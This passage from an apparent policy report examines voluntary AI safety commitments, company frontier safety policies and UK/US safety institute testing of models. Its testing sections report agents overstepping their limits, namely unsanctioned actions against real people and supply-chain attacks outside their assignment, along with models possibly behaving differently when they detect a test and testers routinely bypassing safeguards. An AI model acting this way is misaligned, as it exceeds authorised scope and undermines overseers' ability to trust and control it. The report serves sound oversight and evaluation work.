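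Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed reports in 2025 filed again. The nine that did not were ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, an American research and education service. Five of the nine had pledged to file again. TELUS Digital's parent company did file again, so the loss is slightly smaller than it looks.

In both 2025 and 2026, one American entry has no name. The 2025 entry is Google's, because the OECD's list of the first 19 participants matches the other 18 entries from that spring, leaving only Google. The 2026 entry is probably Google's too, given the company's earlier report and the gap in the list of pledges.

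| Developer | Report in 2025 | On the pledge list, May 2026 | Report in 2026, by 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta, Mistral AI and xAI all joined the arrangement on government testing at Bletchley, but none has published an organisation report. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were ineligible for the first round, which was open only to organisations from countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

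A company that has not filed a report is not necessarily secretive, since IBM has never filed one and it led the 2025 transparency index. But xAI, which tied for last, has not filed one either. A voluntary questionnaire attracts companies that already have something to show, and some of the developers the public knows least about have so far not completed it.

No French organisation filed a report in 2025, but France's efforts during its presidency had a visible effect. Nine of the 31 reports of 2 October 2026 were French, more than from any other country, and a tenth French report followed in November. They came from organisations as different as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a legal technology company. Japan, where the Hiroshima Process began, had led the first round in much the same way. Recruitment by a host government therefore seems to work, though mostly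 with organisations in its own country. By late November 2026 the register still contained no British or Italian organisation.

Most of the fifteen participants that joined the register in October use AI or build applications with it, and Cohere was the only well-known developer of large language models among them. Their participation serves the OECD's aim of including smaller firms, but it reveals little about how developers of the most advanced systems apply the Code.

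### What an outsider can learn from the reports

An organisation report is good evidence of what a company was willing to claim in public on a certain date. Some claims are easy to check, such as that a company pays outsiders who find security flaws or that it publishes a privacy policy. Others concern partners who could confirm or deny them. No one without access to the company can check the most important claims, which concern internal decisions, the security of model weights and the testing of unreleased models.

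Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, when, and with what result. The OECD did not add such a question in version 2.0. It would have been an easy improvement, since a company without an audit could have written "none".

A second weakness is that even truthful answers can describe a company's committees, tests and reporting lines in detail without naming the dangers its own products create. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the Hiroshima framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They argue that companies should have to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one, so that outsiders can judge whether a company is dealing with its most important risks. Question 1A in version 2.0 comes close to this, but only for severe risks and only if the company chooses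 to give examples.

Research suggests that companies avoid certain subjects when they can choose what to report. In early 2026, researchers collected public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample omits several leading developers because they are not publicly listed. The study also counts only the risks companies mention, and a company may well manage a risk that it never discusses in public.

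The best argument for the questionnaire is that it could become a common template. Companies now describe AI risks in many kinds of documents and in different terms. If they all answered the same questions in the same order, researchers could follow practices over time, customers could compare suppliers, and a government that wanted to make reporting compulsory could build on an existing format. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments and large buyers could consider good reports when awarding contracts, which would give companies a reason to file that they now lack.

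Saeri and colleagues point to the history of climate reporting. Companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and in inconsistent formats. An international task force recommended a common framework in 2017, and its work later became part of mandatory standards. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

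The comparison supports a common template more than it supports voluntary reporting, because the 8% followed a legal duty. Emissions can also be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, which mean the same in every company's report, but no comparable measure exists for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Some parts of AI safety could perhaps be measured consistently, such as the number of serious incidents or the share of models that outsiders tested before release, but the OECD asks for neither figure.

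A template also has to stay the same long enough for reports to be compared over time. The 16 organisations that returned in 2026 answered different questions from the year before, in a different format. The OECD had good reasons for the change, but it means that no company's report can be properly compared with its earlier one until the next round.

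## What companies promised on safety and whether they kept it

An organisation report describes what a company already does, whereas a safety commitment is a promise to do something later, so outsiders can ask whether the company kept it.

A complete commitment has five parts: someone who makes the promise, someone who receives it, an act, a condition that triggers the act, and someone who can check whether it was done. A company that says "we take safety seriously" supplies only the first. A developer would supply all five if it promised the British government that the country's AI safety institute could test each new flagship model for two weeks before release. The institute would know whether it got the two weeks.

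A statement of support doesn't commit a company to any action, so nothing the company does later can contradict it. For example, at the Seoul summit of May 2024, the successor to Bletchley, Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

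A frontier safety policy is harder to classify. It can specify what a company will do, and under what conditions, in far more detail than any promise to a government, but the company can usually rewrite it. The policy is a commitment only to the extent that the company has promised someone to follow it.

### What Britain asked for before the summit

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, as the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* recounts. To go with their answers, officials collected good practice in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on 27 October and covers:

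1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what to do as models become more dangerous;
2. model evaluations and red-teaming, by the company and by outsiders;
3. reporting on models and sharing information;
4. security controls, including the protection of model weights;
5. a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities;
6. identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks;
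7. research on the risks of AI;
8. preventing and monitoring misuse;
9. controls on training data, and audits of it.

Many of the companies had already made promises on areas 2 to 7 at the White House in July. The government offered the paper as a set of options for a very small number of developers. It was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" of practices, and it said the paper was not government policy.

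Responsible capability scaling was the newest idea of the nine. For example, a developer might be about to train a model that could become good at breaking into computer networks. The developer first assesses the risk, before training as well as before release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model. It then writes down a *risk threshold*, the level of risk it will not accept, such as a significant increase in the danger of cyberattacks. The threshold should rest on observations specific enough that people with the same information would agree whether the model had reached it. Because a model may improve considerably between tests, the developer also sets a lower warning level.

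Next, the developer decides which safeguards the model must have at the threshold. After adding them, it checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It tells the government when the model reaches the threshold and again before release. The safeguards depend on the stage. The developer may need tighter security before its own staff use the model, and it should try a small or reversible release before a large one or before publishing the weights.

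The developer should also be ready to pause training or restrict access if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are in place. It can prepare by warning customers that they might lose access. Throughout, it should share its risk assessments with governments and other developers, name the people responsible for key decisions, and let outsiders verify that it is following its own procedure.

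The steps that follow a threshold depend on someone recognising that the model has reached it. The government admitted that the science of evaluation was too young for tests to detect every risk reliably, and suggested also using expert forecasts and unexpected observations. This is sensible, but people are less likely to agree about a forecast than about a test score, and agreement was the reason for having a threshold. The government also asked companies to prepare for a pause but did not ask them to promise one.

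### How the companies answered

The UK government published links to seven answers. Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues scored six of them in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, which appeared on the website of a Cambridge research centre. Inflection joined the list late and has no score. The researchers counted 42 practices in the government's paper. A company got 2 points for each practice its policy clearly met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for the rest, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

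| Company | Score | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Wrote about users' data where the government had asked about training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Had not yet published a policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published its policy on capability scaling; slightly weaker security controls |
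| Amazon | 58% | Short answer, with no mention of model cards and no promise of outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; monitoring of misuse |

No company had invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had prepared to withdraw a model quickly in a worst-case misuse scenario. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". The researchers took this as a sign that the government had worded the practice too vaguely.

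The percentages are cruder than they look. A company that "maybe" met every practice would have scored 50%, two points more than Meta. Anthropic lost most of its points through an apparent misreading rather than an unsafe practice. Meta's low score partly reflects the older argument over open models, because it publishes its models' weights and so cannot see how other people use them. The researchers also graded the companies against a list of practices that the government had offered as options. Most importantly, they only compared the companies' documents with the government's, and nobody checked whether the companies did what they had written.

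In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, Nate Soares argued that companies' actual behaviour mattered and their written answers did not. He thought most of Britain's requests were reasonable but wanted them to call for independent risk assessment too, and he proposed a panel of actuaries to estimate the danger from each developer. Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same review, illustrated how little they revealed by asking whether it mattered that one company paid at most $15,000 for reports of flaws and another $20,000.

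Soares ranked Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, and Meta last. The Cambridge review had the same companies in first and last place but put OpenAI fourth. Soares would have given every company an F because he thought any step towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. Two of his other points do not depend on that view. He objected that developers planned to keep building stronger models unless vague conditions were met, instead of stopping by default and specifying the conditions for continuing. He also asked what anyone would do if tests showed that a leading company could not safely proceed while smaller groups were close behind. Britain had not asked about that, and in 2026 Anthropic cited a version of this problem as its reason for rewriting its policy.

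### The Seoul commitments

At Seoul, Britain and South Korea got firmer promises from 16 companies. They included Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, neither of which had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the online archive AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs.

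Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The policy would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them, explain how the company had chosen those thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The company would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks that low.

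The promise to publish a policy is nearly a complete commitment. It has named companies, two governments, an act and a date, and anyone can check it by looking for the document. The promise to stop is weaker. Each company sets the thresholds that would oblige it to stop, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The companies agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not assign anyone to do so. In October 2023 Britain had suggested that developers tell governments when a model reached a threshold. At Seoul the companies promised only to share more detail with "trusted actors", again as appropriate.

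The companies also said that their approaches "may evolve" because the science was still developing, and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

### Who published a policy

In August 2024 the testing laboratory METR found only three published policies to study. METR (2025) examined nine more in March 2025, the month after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted a total of twelve in December. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16. The UK government last added names to its official list on 7 February 2025.

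METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows where each of the 20 stood at the end of 2025.

| Published by December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier safety policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

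Ten of the original 16 had done what they promised, at least in form. IBM had summarised its existing rules on AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, well over a year after the deadline.

Some of the twelve policies lack elements the companies had agreed to include. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere had none of the three. The Seoul text allows thresholds based on something other than capabilities, so a missing capability threshold is not always a failure.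 But the same six companies are also the only ones with conditions for halting both development and deployment, which the pledge not to "develop or deploy" covers.

### Tests of what companies did

Researchers have had more time to check the White House promises of 2023 than the later Seoul commitments. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked each what it had done, and six replied. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues examined those channels in 2024 and found that companies' rules on rewards and legal protection were unclear and uneven, and that people who probed a model for flaws had reason to fear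 legal action. Both checks date from 2024, and companies may have improved their channels since.

Wang and colleagues then ran a fuller test, turning the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applying them to 16 companies. They used only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

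The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven zeros. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, so one that scored zero on protecting weights may still guard them well. But rewards work only if outsiders know about them, so a company that has published nothing about rewards probably doesn't offer any.

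The high scores need the same careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks partly because they made no audio or image models. Every company reported what its model could do, but companies would have done this anyway to sell their models. Meta earned a point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices companies had adopted because of the promises. They also point out that, apart from the promise of public reporting, no company had agreed to publish proof that it was keeping its promises.

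The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review was more critical. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. All four were among the six companies whose policies had covered both halves of the Seoul pledge. For safety frameworks, the reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They asked OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. At xAI they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, although METR had counted xAI's policy among those with conditions for halting deployment.

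The institute's seven reviewers used their judgement to assign grades, so the grades are harder to verify than the policy changes, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. The policy tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what the company's models could do. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The company later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

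Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In the first case, the delay lasts only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant.

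Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". And if Anthropic stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

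Anthropic would have broken its old promise to pause if it had continued with a model that had reached a threshold but lacked the matching safeguards. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and Williams and Freund, who were at first dismayed by the change, report no case in which it failed to. On that evidence, Anthropic did not break the promise, because no situation had required it to pause.

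Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was free to withdraw the promise, because it could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People who relied on the 2023 text had a stronger promise than Karnofsky describes. As Williams and Freund show, its exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

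Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and whether it kept them depends on how one reads a single clause. The clause says the companies' "approaches" to meeting the commitments "may evolve", and those approaches include the pledge not to develop or deploy. Read literally, it lets a company drop the pledge if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But on that reading the companies promised very little at Seoul, and the two governments can hardly have meant to announce a pledge that each company could cancel just by explaining why. A narrower reading, that companies may change their methods but must still stop in the extreme case, makes better sense of the text. On this narrower reading, Anthropic's new policy falls short of what it agreed to in 2024.

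It is fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise before it fell due, rather than breaking it. But the promise was worth having only because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Anyone who thought Anthropic needed less outside control because of its policy may have passed up other safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its third safety level. That same month it narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. The company reasoned that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. That may be right, but when a company changes a standard just as it has to comply, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or made its task easier. Anthropic issued four more versions of its safety policy between April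 and July 2026.

On balance, Williams and Freund came to favor the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. A pledge to pause also gives a company a reason to deny that its model has reached a threshold. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risks. METR reviewed part of the first report, but Anthropic must seek such a review only in narrow circumstances, and it still judges its own progress.

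The reports are an improvement, but they do not replace the pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and might weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is far enough ahead. If every company waits for the others in this way, they can all keep their promises without any of them adding the stronger safeguards.

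### Voluntary promises as a stopgap

Supporters of voluntary commitments, who rarely claim that they should be permanent, argue that AI develops faster than legislation, that nobody yet knows which safeguards to write into law, that promises give companies and governments useful practice, and that a public promise changes what companies do. If all this is true, governments should seek promises until they can pass laws.

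The claim about speed is the easiest of these to accept. The White House obtained its first promises within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and the companies were to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The promises also outlasted an American executive order on AI, which a later administration rescinded. Critics reply that a stopgap can become permanent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may create the illusion of significant action, which could make legislators feel less need to act. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the promises. Anthropic's complaint about slow governments shows at least that the promises had not led to a US federal law by early 2026.

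Too little is known to set a legal threshold for how dangerous a model must be before a company has to stop. Anthropic has studied the biological abilities of its own models for years and still cannot say whether some of them cross such a threshold, so a legislator who set one in 2023 would probably have put it in the wrong place. But much of what companies promised does not depend on a threshold. A law can require a company to publish a policy, report incidents or let an auditor in without settling how dangerous is too dangerous. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done about each part of it, which they could do without better science.

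The practice has been useful. Williams and Freund trace parts of California and New York laws and European Union rules to policies that companies first wrote voluntarily. A critic might object that companies therefore drafted their own regulation. Both claims can be true, and the objection is strongest where a law simply adopts a company's own thresholds.

Companies have been quicker to act on promises that demanded little than on those that could delay a product. The number of published safety policies rose from three to twelve around the Seoul deadline, which is hard to explain by coincidence. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to early testing had not given Britain access by April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer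 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The promise to pause would be the hardest to keep, and four leading companies had weakened or dropped it by mid-2026.

A defender can reply that the companies were right to make the promise conditional, since one company pausing alone may achieve little. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of slowing down together. The Future of Life Institute notes that each attached heavy conditions, requiring several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that all could verify. None had agreed to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. A company can keep such a promise only if it can find out what its rivals are doing, and they have every reason to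 hide it, so someone with access to all of them would have to check. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties oversaw every relevant developer. If governments provide that oversight, the promise is no longer a substitute for regulation.

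## Government testing and the shared scientific report

To check a developer's promises, a government needs evidence from someone other than the developer. The Bletchley summit arranged for this evidence to come from state institutes, which would test models themselves, and from an international team of scientists, which would summarise the research on frontier AI for every government that had attended.

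### The testing statement and the headlines

In the testing statement of 2 November 2023, ten states, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. The UK government, which wrote the statement as chair, divided the work roughly as follows:

- Developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests and for dealing with the weaknesses they find.
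- Governments have an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their own countries, under their own laws.
- The tests should cover national security, public safety and significant harm to society, and should take place both before and after deployment.
- Governments plan, "depending on their circumstances", to pay for public testing teams, exchange staff, work towards shared methods and eventually develop shared standards.
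- Britain would have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

No company promised to hand over a model, and the word "access" does not appear in the text. The phrase about models developed in a government's own country also left Britain in a weak position, since most of the companies were American and Britain could test OpenAI's models, for example, only if OpenAI agreed.

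Sunak described the outcome in stronger terms in his closing speech, announcing a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released" and welcoming the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Journalists mostly adopted his description. The news report *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* opened with developers agreeing to tests before release. The headline of LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) went further, because "vet" suggests that someone can fail a model. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) was more careful, noting that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

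Accounts of who had promised access also differ. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection among the companies that agreed to deepen access. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and dates their promise of pre-release access to the weeks or months before the summit. The companies probably did make some such promise, but they had not put it in the text they agreed at Bletchley, so outsiders could not check its terms.

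Some governments were lukewarm or wanted more. The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* is full of praise for Britain's new institute, but it quotes Germany as "interestedly taking notice". Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

### Early access, late access and the power to block

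Early access lets outsiders use a model before the public can. If testers find a serious weakness then, the developer can still fix it, postpone the release or offer the model to fewer people. Testers who get the model after release can warn users and check the developer's claims, but anyone who wants to misuse the model has it too. The timing matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after release.

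Testers also need to know which version of a model they have. They may get the product that customers will use, or an early version with its safeguards switched off. Testing the early version measures what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. It can't show how dangerous the finished product is, because the safeguards may work.

Testers have no say over a model's release, even with the earliest and fullest access. A government can block a model only if it has the legal power to do so, and the testing statement created no such power. Unlike the British institute, the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers under the AI Act. It can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models itself and ask for corrective measures, and developers that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

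Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at Bletchley that nobody could test complex algorithms exhaustively, so above all developers had to act quickly when problems occurred.

### Two institutes and a dispute about access

Britain built its AI Safety Institute (AISI) out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with an initial budget of £100 million. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the taskforce had spent four months assembling its first testers, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. At the same time, the United States founded its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its budget was much smaller, at $10 million in March 2024. On 1 April 2024 the two agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them, as AISI announced the next day.

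Politico's report on the lack of early access came out later that month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let AISI test their models before release, according to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed this. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without giving AISI early access.

The companies' explanations were partly practical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though Anthropic was working on it with AISI. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to "jumping through hoops" in each jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection is largely consistent with the testing statement, which gave each government the lead on models from its own country.

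The only published agreement contains no promise of access, so the report does not by itself prove that the companies broke their word, though many readers took it as proof. The report may also have missed some tests. AISI had announced in February that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, and both AISI and the companies keep work on unreleased models confidential. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must have known that ministers and the press believed the companies had agreed to early testing. They could have corrected that impression in November and apparently did not.

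The position had improved by October 2024. In a review of its first year, AISI reported "several pre-deployment tests" and published results for four large language models.

### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic gave both institutes temporary access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test. The institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and checked how well its safeguards worked. They asked it questions with known answers, set it multi-step tasks, had scientists watch it work, and tried to trick it into answering forbidden requests.

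The American and British testers gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release and published a summary four weeks after it, on 19 November. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model was mostly similar to the best existing models or somewhat better. Britain withheld its findings on biology, so the public saw only the American ones. On most of the multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model did much worse than human experts, but with specialist software it sometimes did better.

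Both institutes found that they could routinely get around the safeguards they tested. Anthropic heard this and still released the model, though it may have improved the safeguards before the release. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness, so the decision was not unusual. Testing the model did not give the institutes the power to block its release.

In their second joint test, the institutes evaluated o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. They again reported their initial findings to the company before release, and AISI announced the results on 18 December. The institutes did not test the safeguards this time because they had an early version without all the protections planned for the public one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

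The o1 report also shows how such tests work. For a multi-step task, the testers' software describes the goal and the available tools to the model. The model writes a command, and the software runs it in an isolated virtual computer and returns the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. The early o1 often made formatting errors when using tools. Such errors can make a capable model look incapable, so the testers adjusted their prompts and software, ran the whole set of tasks, fixed more faults and ran it again. They still spent far less on each attempt than a human expert would have cost, and warned that their scores might be too low.

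o1 did better than the earlier models on security tasks in the American tests but not in the British ones. Specialists from two American security agencies also read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The institutes wrote that nobody should take their results as a sign that a system was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes now did some of the testing, as Sunak had wanted, but the companies still decided whether the results were good enough.

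### What AISI found in 2025 and 2026

AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they had examined, but it was becoming harder. Finding a general method took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. Companies can measure this for their own models, but a state institute can test several companies' models with the same staff and methods, which makes the comparison more useful.

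The tests of spring 2026 had the same advantage. In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and published its results, which showed a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same kinds of task. The two models scored nearly the same on expert-level work, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Governments could therefore see that the new abilities were not limited to one company.

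That summer, during a routine AISI security evaluation, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 documented actions and named the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI disclosed the incident and had tightened its test environment's security by 1 October, though it said more work remained. An institute that tests dangerous abilities needs containment at least as good as the developers' own, and the testing statement had not mentioned this need.

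AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of its assignment, using a simulation with the filters that normally block attacks switched off.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software that was outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out the limits. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

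These percentages can't be used to estimate how often customers will see such behaviour, because OpenAI's normal safeguards should block it and AISI warned that the model may have acted differently after it detected signs of a simulation. They are still a useful check on the developer. OpenAI had told customers that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's simulations Astra was worse. Both results may be correct, since the two organisations used different tests.

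The last major test of the year was on a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Astra, broke in on all 12 attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that the safeguards were again off, and that the simulation does not prove an AI could get past a capable security team. The result also leaves AISI with a practical problem, because a test that new models always pass can no longer measure how much better the next one is.

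| Model | Test | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both institutes, for a limited period before release on 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | Both institutes, on an early version before release on 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI, in April 2026 | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, before release on 3 September 2026, with security filters off | 28 September 2026, with further results in December |
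| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, on a version from before release, with security safeguards off | December 2026, about two weeks after release |

For the two models of 2024 and both Astra models, the institutes published their findings only after the product was on sale. Testers need time to check their work, and a company may reasonably not want them to describe an unreleased product. But the delay lets the developer present the findings first. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* shows that the outline of AISI's result was public around the time Astra launched. AISI published its own account 25 days after the launch.

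Ministers may hear about test results sooner. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI shared the December results with the prime minister before publishing them. The day before publication, the prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also used the results to urge organisations to reassess their defences. The results now reach people who can act on them, although a major cyberattack on a British ministry the week before had also given the government reason for concern.

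### The network, its new names and the developers outside it

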